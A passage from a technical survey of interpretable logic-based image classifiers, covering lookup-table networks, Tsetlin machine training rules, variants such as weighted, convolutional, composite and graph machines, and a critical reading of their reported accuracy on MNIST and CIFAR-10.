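Table lookups account for less than half of the 13.3 billion operations. In the first third of the network, six layers each have 128 output channels, and each channel uses 256 trees of five tables at 1,024 positions. Together, these layers perform about a billion table lookups, and the rest of the network adds about 0.8 billion. Fojcik and colleagues count a four-input table as three gates, so the lookups take roughly 5 billion operations. The remaining 8 billion or so are used for comparing, counting and rescaling.

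### Integer arithmetic inside a logic network

Whether ResoLUT is still a logic network depends on how much arithmetic the term allows. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat small integer adders and comparators as hard logic in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*. This is reasonable because gates can carry out any arithmetic on integers of limited size, and even a plain gate network counts bits in its group sum.

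However, this definition also covers ordinary convolutional networks with integer weights, since gates can multiply too. Fojcik and colleagues use a different criterion in their comparison table, marking networks as hybrid if numerical parts remain. They list their own as a lookup-table network, although it keeps an integer stream and multiplies by a scale factor in every channel. By their own criterion, "hybrid" would be the better label.

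ResoLUT counts votes in every layer and passes the totals on as numbers, whereas a plain gate network counts only once, after the last gates. Removing the fifth table from every tree lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the counter can combine the four-input tables almost as well on its own. Rounding the stream to one bit lowered accuracy by 4.85 points in the eight-layer network, even after further training, while three bits were enough to avoid any loss. Both results come from single experiments on CIFAR-10, but they suggest that sums of votes matter more to accuracy than the logic that joins the tables.

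The tables aren't useful as rules either. One of them might output 1 when channel 47 is above level 6 at the top left of the window and below level 9 in the centre. The condition is exact, but channel 47 is a feature the teacher learned, and nobody has explained what it responds to. The table also only approximates part of one filter's response to that channel, and its output is one vote among 1,280. A person could in principle trace the whole network, but at one table lookup per second, a single image would take more than fifty years.

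Exact tables don't solve this problem, although they make a network easier for a solver to check. Benamira and colleagues read rules out of TTNet only for tabular data. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one rule gives a point to anyone with more than 11 years of education, or with investment gains or losses above certain amounts. People can understand this rule because its inputs have names. Benamira and colleagues note that the model is interpretable only if its input features are. In an image network, the tables after the first layer take their inputs from other tables, and those inputs have no names.

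Li and colleagues converted a small language model that sorts tweets by emotion into a circuit of conditions on words, with readability as a goal. Words that the circuit treats alike share an input code, so a person can interpret the code for "exhausted" from the other words that share it, such as "feel" and "alone". The original model classified 74.7% of the test tweets correctly. A circuit that selects the relevant words by comparing integer scores reached 67.7%, and one that uses rules for every step before the final vote reached 56.4%. A simple model that only adds up a weight for each word fragment reached 64.0%.

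## Training a Tsetlin machine

The clauses of a Tsetlin machine are Boolean throughout training, unlike relaxed gates. The machine learns without gradients, by moving integer counters up or down by one. Granmo published the method in 2018, and researchers have since added weights, shared clauses and limits on clause length, but the basic method is the same.

### Automata, clauses and votes

Each clause has one Tsetlin automaton per literal, so a clause over a thresholded MNIST digit has 1,568. Each automaton is a counter with 2N states that excludes its literal from the clause in states 1 to N and includes it in states N + 1 to 2N. A reward moves the counter away from the middle, while a penalty moves it towards the middle and can take it across to the other side. An included literal drops out after one penalty if its automaton is in state N + 1, and after N consecutive penalties if it is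 in state 2N.

Each class has its own clauses. Half have positive polarity and vote for the class when they match an image, and the other half have negative polarity and vote against it. The class sum is

v = number of matching positive clauses − number of matching negative clauses

If 15 positive and 3 negative clauses match for a class, its sum v is 12. The machine picks the class with the highest sum (argmax).

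For MNIST, Granmo used 4,000 clauses per class, which required about 63 million automata. After training, the machine needs to store only one bit per automaton, showing whether that automaton includes its literal, so the rules fit into about 8 megabytes. These rules classified 98.2% of the test digits correctly.

### The feedback rules

Type I feedback makes a clause match images like the current one. Type II feedback stops a clause from matching an image it shouldn't. In the table, s is the specificity, a number above 1 that the designer chooses.

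| Feedback | Clause output | Literal | Change to the counter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1 | 1 | +1 with probability (s − 1)/s | the clause memorises the pattern |
| Type I | 1 | 0 | −1 with probability 1/s | literals that don't fit the pattern move further out |
| Type I | 0 | 0 or 1 | −1 with probability 1/s | the clause loses literals until it matches something |
| Type II | 1 | 0 | +1 always | a literal that blocks the image moves closer to the clause |
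| Type II | 1 | 1 | none | |
| Type II | 0 | 0 or 1 | none | |

Granmo states these rules as rewards and penalties, but a program can implement them by adding to and subtracting from each automaton's counter. Raising the counter rewards an automaton that includes its literal and penalises one that excludes it. In *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing*, Glimsdal and Granmo (2021) call the three kinds of change memorising, forgetting and invalidating.

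The full training procedure is as follows:

1. Set every counter at random to N or N + 1.
2. Take a training image and draw one wrong class at random.
3. Evaluate the clauses of the right class and the wrong class, and compute both class sums. Replace any sum above T with T and any sum below −T with −T, where T is a second setting, the target.
4. Give each clause of the right class feedback with probability (T − v)/2T. Positive clauses get Type I and negative clauses get Type II.
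5. Give each clause of the wrong class feedback with probability (T + v)/2T, using that class's own sum. Positive clauses get Type II and negative clauses get Type I.
6. Change the counters as the table prescribes, keep them between 1 and 2N, and go on to the next image.

This image does not update the other eight classes. If all ten classes are equally common, each is still used as the wrong class as often as the right one.

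At the start, each MNIST clause includes about 784 literals and matches almost nothing. With s = 10, each Type I update removes about a tenth of the remaining literals, so hardly any are left after about sixty such updates. The clause then matches some image and starts to memorise it. It may also become empty for a while. The training library *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) sets an empty clause's output to 1 during training, so that it can gain literals again, and to 0 during classification, so that it casts no vote.

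### The target and the specificity

The target T determines when the machine stops learning from an image. If T = 20 and the class sum for the image's correct class is 12, each clause of that class receives feedback with probability (20 − 12)/40 = 0.2. With a sum of −12 the probability is 0.8, and at 20 or more it is zero. If a wrong class has the sum of 12, the probability for its clauses is (20 + 12)/40 = 0.8. Feedback becomes less likely on images that already have enough votes, so clauses can specialise in the others.

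Images with unclear labels settle below the target. Helin and colleagues calculated where the upward and downward pressure on a class sum balance:

v = T × (2P − 1)

Here P is the probability that an image with these bits belongs to the class. If P is 0.8 and T is 20, the sum settles around 12. Type I feedback is then possible in 80% of cases and occurs in those cases with probability 0.2, while Type II is possible in the other 20% and occurs there with probability 0.8. In a simulation with a single repeated pattern, the sums leveled off near the values this formula predicts.

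The specificity s controls how many images a clause should match. Let q be the share of Type I updates in which the clause and a given literal are both 1. The literal's counter rises with probability q × (s − 1)/s and falls with probability (1 − q)/s, and these are equal when q = 1/s. With s = 10, a literal therefore tends to enter the clause if the longer clause would still match more than a tenth of the images that provide the feedback. A higher s produces longer clauses that match rarer patterns. For MNIST, Granmo also used an option called boosting, which always applies the +1 in the table's first row and lowers the threshold from 1/10 to 1/11.

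The same calculation explains why clauses collect useless literals. The corner pixel of an MNIST digit is blank in practically every image, so adding "corner blank" to a clause doesn't reduce the number of matches, and Type I feedback pushes the clause to include it. The clause gets longer but matches the same digits. Helin and colleagues also note that a larger s lets clauses include literals that have the same value throughout the training data.

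### One clause through two updates

This example follows a positive clause for the digit 1, with N = 100, s = 10 and T = 20. The four pixels that matter are "centre" (row 14, column 14), "left" (row 14, column 6), "right" (row 14, column 22) and "upper" (row 9, column 14). Each name stands for the literal that is true when the pixel is dark. The clause starts as centre AND NOT left, because only the counters for those two literals are above 100.

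| Literal | Counter at the start | Value in the 1 | Counter after Type I | Value in the 8 | Counter after Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 104 | 1 | 105 | 1 | 105 |
| NOT centre | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 41 |
| left | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 61 |
| NOT left | 102 | 1 | 103 | 1 | 103 |
| right | 97 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 97 |
| NOT right | 100 | 1 | **101** | 1 | 101 |
| upper | 99 | 1 | 100 | 0 | **101** |
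| NOT upper | 55 | 0 | 55 | 1 | 55 |

The first image is an upright 1, and the clause matches it. The class sum is 12, so the clause has a one-in-five chance of getting feedback, and here it gets Type I feedback. Each true literal rises with probability 0.9, and each false one falls with probability 0.1. In this run all four true literals rise, which happens about 66% of the time, and one false literal falls. NOT right crosses the middle, so the clause becomes centre AND NOT left AND NOT right.

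The second image is an 8 whose loops meet at the centre pixel. The machine has randomly selected 1 as the wrong class. The class sum for 1 is −4, so each of its clauses has a (20 − 4)/40 = 0.4 chance of feedback. The clause matches the 8 and receives Type II feedback, which raises all four false literals. One of these is "upper", which is false in the 8 because the upper pixel lies in the hole of the upper loop, but true in the 1. "Upper" crosses the middle and joins the clause, which now rejects the 8 and still accepts the 1.

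Type II feedback also raised the counter for NOT centre, although the clause already contained centre. If the clause ever included both literals, it could not match any input. Type I feedback would then occasionally lower all the clause's counters until one of the two literals dropped out.

### Training without gradients

Because these steps involve no relaxation, a Tsetlin machine has no discretisation gap, apart from the small change in how it treats empty clauses.

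The drawback is that a Tsetlin machine has no error signal to pass back through several layers. A plain Tsetlin machine has one layer of clauses followed by a vote. Granmo sketched deeper versions in which every layer trains directly on the labels, but added that it was unclear how to train them effectively.

Granmo also argues that training has no local optima, meaning that it can't get stuck on a set of rules that is merely better than its neighbours. He treats the automata as players in a game and shows that, for the clauses of an optimal formula, no single automaton gains by switching its decision. He then sketches why the machine should reach such a state. The analysis assumes that a suitable value of s exists for every pattern and that enough clauses are available. It is a reason to expect sensible rules on small problems, but a builder can't rely on it for photographs. Abeyrathna,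 Abouzeid and colleagues (2023) are more careful. In *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*, they analyse only XOR and OR and call their general conclusion a conjecture.

### Weighted and shared clauses

The 2018 machine needs ten copies of a clause to give a pattern ten votes, while a weighted machine can use one clause with a weight of ten. If the weights are whole numbers, the weight rises by 1 when the clause matches and receives Type I feedback, and falls by 1 when the clause matches and receives Type II feedback. Because one clause can cast many votes, designers usually set T much higher.

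*The Weighted Tsetlin Machine* (2019), which used fractional weights, reports similar accuracy to the plain machine with 3 to 50 times fewer clauses, and higher accuracy on MNIST with the same number. The gain in accuracy is hard to see in more recent tests. Thambawita and colleagues trained plain and weighted machines with 2,000 clauses per class in several software libraries. The plain machines reached 97.90% to 98.21% with the recommended batch sizes, and the weighted ones reached 98.07% to 98.17%, apart from one failed run. The comparison isn't exact, because the weighted machines had a different target and fewer passes through the data, but any gain at this size is small.

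Weights make a model easier to read mainly by reducing the number of clauses. *A Regression Tsetlin Machine with Integer Weighted Clauses for Compact Pattern Representation* (2020) suggests that whole-number weights are also easier to interpret than fractions, since a clause with a weight of 7 is equivalent to seven copies of that clause. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as an assumption.

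A coalesced machine shares its clauses between classes. Each clause has one weight per class, which is positive if the clause votes for the class and negative if it votes against it. For example, a clause that detects a closed loop at the top can support the digits 8 and 9 and oppose 1. Type I feedback to a matching clause moves the weight one step away from zero, and Type II moves it one step towards zero.

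Glimsdal and Granmo compared a Tsetlin machine with shared clauses to one with separate weighted clauses on MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of cursive Japanese characters. Both machines were convolutional, so their clauses tested small patches of the image.

| Clauses per class | 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, separate | 97.86% | 98.82% | 99.14% | 99.33% |
| MNIST, shared | 98.33% | 99.03% | 99.18% | 99.29% |
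| Kuzushiji-MNIST, separate | 71.99% | 92.75% | 94.89% | 96.08% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, shared | 89.66% | 93.71% | 95.05% | 96.33% |

(The paper's abstract attributes the jump from 71.99% to 89.66% to Fashion-MNIST, but the results table lists it under Kuzushiji-MNIST.)

Sharing clauses between classes helps most when there are few clauses, and on MNIST the accuracy advantage is gone at 8,000 clauses per class. The coalesced machine still learned faster at that size, exceeding 99.3% accuracy in its 19th pass through the data, compared with the 57th for separate clauses. Sharing gives a reader fewer clauses to go through for the same accuracy, but each clause is harder to interpret because it no longer belongs to one class and its role depends on ten weights.

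### Dropping clauses at random

Large Tsetlin machines can overfit, with many clauses capturing noise or repeating one another. In *Drop Clause*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021) first tried using fewer clauses, but accuracy fell. They then borrowed an idea from neural networks and switched off randomly chosen clauses for each pass through the training data. The remaining clauses have to cover the patterns of the missing ones, usually with different literals. All clauses vote in the finished machine.

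| Share of clauses dropped | 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.45% | 99.35% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 70.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

The gain of 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the reported variation of 0.4 points, but the gain of 0.15 points on MNIST is smaller than the variation of 0.25 points. Dropping half the clauses also cut the time per pass on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 33 seconds.

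Sharma and colleagues also claim better interpretability, but they offer little evidence. They show heatmaps for a few photographs in which the votes follow the object's outline slightly more closely. The clauses don't necessarily get shorter, and the researchers concede that they can be long and hard for people to interpret.

### Limiting the length of a clause

Abeyrathna and colleagues limit clause length directly with a literal budget, which changes one condition in the Type I rules. If a clause has more literals than the budget allows, the machine treats it as if it didn't match, even when it does. Every counter then falls with probability 1/s, and the clause loses literals until it is back within the budget. The limit is soft, because Type II feedback can still add literals at any time.

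The table shows the effect on MNIST and on CIFAR-2, a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

| Budget | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-2 accuracy | Average literals per clause, CIFAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.09% | 69.82% | 30.8 |
| 2 | 97.42% | 79.65% | 30.1 |
| 4 | 98.34% | 87.01% | 13.5 |
| 8 | 98.40% | 91.21% | 6.8 |
| 16 | 98.42% | 93.23% | 10.8 |
| 32 | 98.38% | 93.99% | 20.1 |
| 64 | 98.33% | 94.24% | 34.1 |
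| None | 98.32% | 94.18% | 60.4 |

On MNIST, a budget of four literals per clause does not reduce accuracy. Most of the literals in an unrestricted clause are evidently unnecessary there, as the example of the blank corner suggests. Photographs require more literals. On CIFAR-2, a budget of 32 cuts the average clause length to a third and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, but a budget of 8 lowers it by three points. Of the four variants, the budget improves the readability of a single clause the most. It doesn't reduce the number of clauses, though, so a person still has to add up all their votes.

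When the budget is too tight, clauses can end up far longer than it allows, as the first rows of the table show. With a budget of one literal, the average CIFAR-2 clause has 30.8. Clauses short enough to meet the budget match too many images of the wrong class, so Type II feedback keeps adding literals and the budget keeps removing them. Abeyrathna and colleagues found that the counters for these literals stay near their midpoint, and the literals swap in and out until training stops. These literals don't necessarily help with classification, so reading them as rules would be a mistake.

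### How training fails

Too few clauses lead to low accuracy even on the training images, because some patterns have no clause to represent them. This probably happened in the separate machine with 50 clauses per class on Kuzushiji-MNIST, since many of those characters have several different written forms. An overfitted machine has high accuracy on the training images and clearly lower accuracy on new ones. But a gap alone doesn't mean that training should stop. In Granmo's MNIST machine, test accuracy was still rising towards 98.2% while training accuracy approached 99.9%.

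A builder can check whether T is badly chosen by recording the sum of the correct class during training. If T is far higher than the sums the clauses can reach, feedback continues on images the machine already classifies correctly, and its clauses keep changing. If T is too low, training on an image stops as soon as it has a handful of net votes, and a change in a few clauses can then change its label. Granmo found that using more clauses and a higher T made learning on MNIST faster, steadier and more accurate, so it makes sense to raise the two together.

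If s is too low, clauses are short, general and often identical. In a small simulation with three input bits, Helin and colleagues counted 15 distinct clauses at s = 2 and 22 at s = 5. If s is too high, clauses become long and each matches few images. In Granmo's experiments on the noisy XOR problem, accuracy rose with s up to a point and then gradually declined, and he chose s = 3.9. But when Helin and colleagues lowered s from 20 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 64 literals, accuracy fell by only two points.

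Very long clauses are easy to detect by counting literals and often go unnoticed only because they may not reduce accuracy. The unrestricted CIFAR-2 machine, with 60 literals per clause, was as accurate as the one with a budget of 64. Anyone who intends to read the clauses should record their average length alongside accuracy and check whether the literals stay the same from one pass to the next.

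Accuracy can also collapse late in training. In tests by Thambawita and colleagues, one library's weighted machine reached 97.5% on MNIST by its sixth pass but ended at 10.49%, no better than guessing. That library differs from the others in its starting states and in sharing clauses. It normally restores the best version at the end of training, but this feature was switched off for the test. Keeping the version that scores best on held-out training images can provide the same protection.

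Training can also fail when too many images are processed at once. The 2018 method updates the counters after every image, but graphics processors are faster with batches. The updates for a whole batch are computed from the same outdated clauses and class sums, so dozens of images can push one counter in the same direction after the target has been reached. On a small test with 4 by 4 pixel images, Thambawita and colleagues got about 99.6% accuracy with batches of up to 50 images, 92.5% with 100 and 60.5% with 500. A plain machine trained on MNIST still worked with batches of 512, but its accuracy fell to between 71% and 81% at 1,024. They recommend batches of 16 to 64, which also reached the best accuracy fastest.

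## Applying Tsetlin machines to images

In a standard Tsetlin machine, each clause tests fixed pixels. Granmo and colleagues introduced the convolutional Tsetlin machine in 2019. Each of its clauses describes a small patch, and the machine searches the whole image for a match. Later work on photographs builds on this version.

### Clauses over patches

For MNIST, they used patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Such a patch fits into a 28 by 28 image at 19 positions across and 19 down, which makes 361 patches. The machine tests each clause on every patch, and the clause outputs 1 for the image if at least one patch satisfies it:

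c = c₁ OR c₂ OR … OR c₃₆₁

Each patch's input also includes bits for its location. The column is a number from 1 to 19, represented in a thermometer code by 18 bits, from "column above 1" to "column above 18". The row takes another 18 bits.

| Part of the input | Bits | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100 | 200 |
| Column | 18 | 36 |
| Row | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 136 | 272 |

(The formula in the 2019 paper adds one bit for every position, which gives 138 bits and 276 literals. In a thermometer code, the nineteenth bit has the same value for every patch, so it carries no information.)

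A patch clause takes up about a sixth as much space as a clause over a whole digit, which can include any of 1,568 literals. The largest patch-based machine for MNIST had 8,000 clauses per class, and storing which literals they include takes about 2.7 megabytes. The plain machine from 2018 needed about 8 megabytes for half as many clauses.

The location literals can limit where a pattern lies. For example, "column above 8" and NOT "column above 17" restrict a clause to columns 9 to 17. One learned clause for the upper right part of a 0 has these limits and also requires rows 1 to 6, which leaves 54 of the 361 positions. A clause without location literals accepts its pattern anywhere.

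Because of the OR, a clause outputs 1 whether it matches one patch or twenty. It also can't require one pattern to lie next to another unless both fit in the same patch. Two clauses can match different patches and vote for the same class, but the vote doesn't depend on how those patches are arranged.

### Choosing a patch to learn from

Feedback works as in the plain machine, except that the machine first picks one patch at random, with equal probability, from those that satisfy the clause. It then uses only that patch's literals to update the counters. If no patch satisfies the clause, the machine skips the draw, because the only feedback that applies is the random removal of literals.

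Granmo and colleagues chose a random draw so that different clauses would learn different parts of a digit. The draw also tends to restrict each clause to a region of the image. With s = 5, their setting for MNIST, Type I feedback favours including a literal if it and the clause are both true in more than a fifth of the updates. Suppose a clause matches most of the images that provide this feedback, usually in rows 1 to 6. The literal "row above 3" is then true in about half of the draws and its negation in the other half, so the feedback pushes both towards inclusion. Whichever is included first keeps the other out, because the clause then matches only on one side of that boundary.

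Type II feedback is less effective here than in a plain machine. It adds a literal that is false in the drawn patch, which stops that patch from matching. The image can still satisfy the clause through another patch where the literal is true, so the machine may need several updates before the clause stops matching the image.

### Accuracy on MNIST

The 99.4% MNIST accuracy often cited for the convolutional machine is the peak from a single run. Granmo and colleagues tested the machine after each of 250 passes through the training data, and it scored highest, at 99.40%, after pass 234. Choosing a pass by its test score slightly overstates a model's accuracy. The mean over the last 100 passes of the same run was 99.33%. A plain machine reached 98.57% in the same comparison.

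Thambawita and colleagues got 98.94% to 99.12% accuracy with 2,000 clauses per class in several software libraries, slightly below the 99.22% that the 2019 paper reports for that size. They used a fixed brightness threshold instead of an adaptive one and trained for only 30 passes over the data. Their weighted machines of the same size without convolution mostly reached about 98.1%, so convolution removed roughly half of the errors. But on a single processor thread, one pass took 354 seconds with convolution and 7.4 seconds without.

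Adding clauses beyond this size barely improves accuracy on MNIST. In a separate test with batches of up to 64 images, Thambawita and colleagues found accuracies between 99.02% and 99.29% for every size from 1,000 to 64,000 clauses per class.

### CIFAR-10 with a single machine

Photographs were much harder to classify. Grønningsæter and colleagues trace the first notable result to a 2020 master's thesis by Mathisen and Smørvik, who compared four kinds of Tsetlin machine on a modified version of CIFAR-10. The convolutional machine did best, with 60.7% accuracy.

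The next large gain came from Sharma and colleagues, who reached 75.1% by dropping clauses. They posted the result in 2021, but later papers date it to 2023, when it appeared at a conference. Dropping clauses accounts for only 5.8 of the 14.4 percentage points gained since the thesis. Much of the rest probably comes from using 60,000 clauses, but the thesis used a modified dataset, so the two results can't be compared exactly.

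Converting images to bits in a better way can raise accuracy about as much as dropping clauses. Sharma and colleagues used adaptive Gaussian thresholding, which scored 5.2 points lower than a colour thermometer when Grønningsæter and colleagues compared image conversions. Grønningsæter and colleagues list no dropped clauses among their settings, so combining a colour thermometer with dropped clauses might raise accuracy further.

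The number of clauses matters far more here than on MNIST. The table shows the accuracy of the thermometer machine with 5 by 5 patches.

| Clauses | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 64.5% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

Each doubling adds about two points, with slightly smaller gains at the end.

The best guide to the accuracy of a plain machine of moderate size is the 65% that Helin and colleagues reported in 2025. Their machine had 2,000 clauses per class, patches of 3 by 3 pixels and a limit of 64 literals per clause. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor. They describe 60% to 70% as the normal range for a single convolutional machine.

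With eight bits per colour value, a 3 by 3 patch has 216 colour bits and 58 location bits, so each clause can include any of 548 literals. However, a clause covers only 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels at a time, so it can describe a patch of green near the bottom edge but not the outline of a horse. Slightly larger patches help little. With 64,000 clauses, thermometer machines reached 74.3% with 3 by 3 patches, 75.1% with 4 by 4 and 75.4% with 5 by 5.

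Single machines have also classified larger colour images. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) trained one on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They report an F1 score of 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. The F1 score combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of actual attributes that the model finds.

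That small difference should be treated with caution. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a machine with standard feedback had an F1 score on CelebA of 55.2% when every attribute counted equally, and 68.0% when common attributes counted more. The paper's best version reached 63.9% and 73.8%. These scores are so far below 86.56% that the two papers probably calculate F1 differently, so their figures shouldn't be compared directly.

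### Composites of several machines

The highest accuracies on CIFAR-10 come from composites, which are teams of separately trained machines proposed in *TMComposites* (Granmo, 2023). Each machine, called a specialist, receives the same image in a different encoding. The composite adds the specialists' class sums and picks the class with the highest total.

The sums need scaling first, because the specialists have different targets T. In Granmo's CIFAR-10 composite, T was 1,500 for the colour thermometers, 500 for an adaptive threshold and 50 for a histogram of gradients. Without scaling, the thermometers would outvote the others. The composite therefore divides each machine's class sums by

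α = largest class sum − smallest class sum

taken over all classes and all images in a collection. The table shows an invented example in which the specialists disagree about a picture of a cat.

| Specialist | α | Sum for cat | Sum for dog | Scaled, cat | Scaled, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Colour thermometer | 3,000 | 300 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
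| Histogram of gradients | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 530 | 760 | **0.60** | 0.45 |

The raw sums give "dog" because the thermometer's numbers are larger, while the scaled sums give "cat". A builder should fix α in advance, for example from the training images. If the program calculated α from only the image being classified, every specialist's scaled sums would span exactly 1, and a specialist with ten nearly equal sums would have as much influence as one with a single sum well above the rest.

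A composite works best if a high class sum indicates that the machine is right. Granmo tested this on CIFAR-100 by ranking the test images according to their highest class sum. Accuracy rose as he left out more of the images with low sums, and eventually reached 100%. The loss-guided machines from 2026 may suit composites even better, because their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. With the standard cross-entropy loss, they cut the calibration error by a factor of 3 to 11 on six datasets, not including CIFAR-10.

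Granmo's specialists had 2,000 clauses each on CIFAR-10 and 16,000 on CIFAR-100.

| Specialists | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| A: adaptive threshold, 10 by 10 patches | 57.0% | 35.1% |
| B: colour thermometer, 3 by 3 | 62.1% | 42.7% |
| C: colour thermometer, 4 by 4 | 62.7% | 43.4% |
| D: histogram of gradients | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| A + D | 68.0% | 38.9% |
| A + B | 68.6% | 49.6% |
| A + C | 68.7% | 49.2% |
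| A + B + C | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| A + B + C + D | 75.1% | 52.2% |

(The composite's 75.1% on CIFAR-10 happens to equal the result with dropped clauses.)

The histogram of gradients was the best single specialist on CIFAR-10 and added 3.4 points when combined with the other three. Granmo tested no team without the adaptive threshold, so its contribution is unknown.

He argues that the specialists complement each other. His evidence is six example images from each end of each ranking, where the adaptive-threshold machine had high class sums for images with large structures, and the thermometer machine for images with distinctive colour textures. Part of the gain may come simply from combining several classifiers, which often helps because some of their random errors cancel out. In the table, adding C to A and B raised accuracy by 3.1 points, even though B and C differ only in patch size. The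 paper doesn't test a team of four identical specialists with different random seeds, which would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

### The 82.8% composite

In 2024, Grønningsæter and colleagues combined 22 Tsetlin machines, called specialists, and reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They converted the images in seven ways, two of which were kinds of colour thermometer. They used each colour thermometer with three patch sizes and each of the other five conversions in a single set-up, for eleven set-ups in total. They trained each set-up twice, once with mirrored copies of the training images and once without, to produce the 22 specialists.

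| Specialist | Patch | 2,000 clauses | 64,000 clauses | 64,000 clauses, with mirrored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour thermometer | 5 by 5 | 64.5% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Colour thermometer | 4 by 4 | 64.6% | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| Colour thermometer | 3 by 3 | 63.6% | 74.3% | 72.7% |
| Adaptive colour thermometer | 5 by 5 | 62.0% | 73.3% | 72.9% |
| Adaptive colour thermometer | 4 by 4 | 61.3% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
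| Adaptive colour thermometer | 3 by 3 | 60.8% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Adaptive Gaussian threshold | 5 by 5 | 57.9% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| Adaptive mean threshold | 10 by 10 | 57.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Histogram of gradients | whole image | 64.2% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Otsu's threshold | 10 by 10 | 56.9% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Canny edges | 10 by 10 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 62.4% |

Combining different specialists improved accuracy more than adding clauses did. With 2,000 clauses each, the specialists reached at most 65.4% individually and 79.5% together. That composite has 44,000 clauses in total, while the best single machine has 64,000 and reached 75.4%. Enlarging every specialist to 64,000 clauses raised the composite's accuracy by only 3.3 points, and the last doubling, from 32,000 clauses, accounted for 0.1 of those points.

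Grønningsæter and colleagues didn't test the composite with any specialists removed, so it is unclear which ones contribute most to the 82.8%. The plain colour thermometers score highest alone. Twelve of the 22 specialists use some kind of colour thermometer, so together they have a large influence on the total. But a specialist with a lower score can contribute more if it makes different mistakes from the others. The histogram of gradients is a good candidate, since its clauses cover the whole image and can combine features that are far apart.

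The 82.8% may be slightly too high. Grønningsæter and colleagues chose the settings for each specialist by comparing accuracies over 50 trials, and they don't mention setting aside images for this. If they used the test images, the settings would be slightly overfitted to those images.

This still appears to be the highest accuracy any Tsetlin machine has reached on CIFAR-10. Helin and colleagues cited it as the best result in 2025, and no result from 2026 seems to have beaten it.

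### Nested clauses on graphs

A graph Tsetlin machine can describe how two patches are arranged, which a composite's patch clauses can't do even when their votes are combined. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes this design. The machine's input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. For an image, each node can be a patch, with edges to the patches above, below and beside it.

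Each clause has one component per layer. Take a machine with two layers, in which clause 1 should detect a grey patch directly below a blue one:

1. The machine tests the first component of every clause on the contents of every node. For clause 1 this component is "the patch is grey", and for clause 2 it is "the patch is blue".
2. Wherever a component is true, the node sends a message to its neighbours that identifies the clause and the direction of the edge.
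3. The machine tests the second components on the messages that have arrived. For clause 1, this component requires a message about clause 2 from the node above.
4. A clause is true at a node if all its components are true there, and true for the image if it is true at any node. The clauses then vote as usual.

Other clauses can also use the message about the blue patch, so the machine doesn't have to learn "blue" again for each combination. With a third layer, a clause could depend on nodes two steps away.

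According to the paper's abstract, the graph machine is 3.86 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a convolutional one. Their accuracies are 70.28% and 66.42%. But this result is not evidence about nested clauses, because the experiment used unconnected patches and a single layer. The nodes could not send messages, so the graph machine worked like an ordinary convolutional machine.

Each node in the graph machine contained both an adaptive Gaussian threshold and a colour thermometer, while the convolutional machine received only the threshold. Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues suggest that this extra information is the likely reason for the graph machine's gain. The graph machine scored lower than the convolutional machine on MNIST (98.42% against 98.93%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images (89.49% against 91.05%).

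The graph machine's input format may partly explain the lower scores. It assigns each possible feature of a node, such as a particular dark pixel, to one or more bits in a long row called a hypervector. The published settings list 138 features for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10, but only 128 bits for either dataset, so some features have to share bits, and a clause can't always distinguish them.

Only one of the image experiments used connected nodes. It divided MNIST digits into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness, and connected those that lay close together. The graph machine reached 88.09% according to the results table, or 89.24% according to the text. Two graph neural networks had scored 75.62% and 91.11% on the same data. All these scores are far below normal for MNIST, probably because superpixels discard much of a digit's shape.

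The best evidence for nesting comes from a task of identifying which of five viruses a genetic sequence came from, using its first 500 letters. A one-layer machine classified 59.81% of the test sequences correctly, and a two-layer machine 95.14%. Letters in a sequence have a clear order that messages can convey, and patches in a photograph have a similar spatial order. Connected patches would therefore be worth testing on CIFAR-10, which the paper doesn't do.

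## Comparing accuracy with convolutional networks

Whether a rule-based classifier matches a convolutional network depends on the network, the images and the training conditions. Granmo and colleagues call the convolutional Tsetlin machine competitive with simple four-layer convolutional networks, but they tested it only on MNIST, two similar collections of small grey images and an artificial XOR problem. Petersen and colleagues claim that LogicTreeNet achieves state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, but the other networks in their table are all designed to use little computation. Both claims can be true even though an ordinary convolutional network makes far fewer errors on photographs.

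### Accuracies and error ratios

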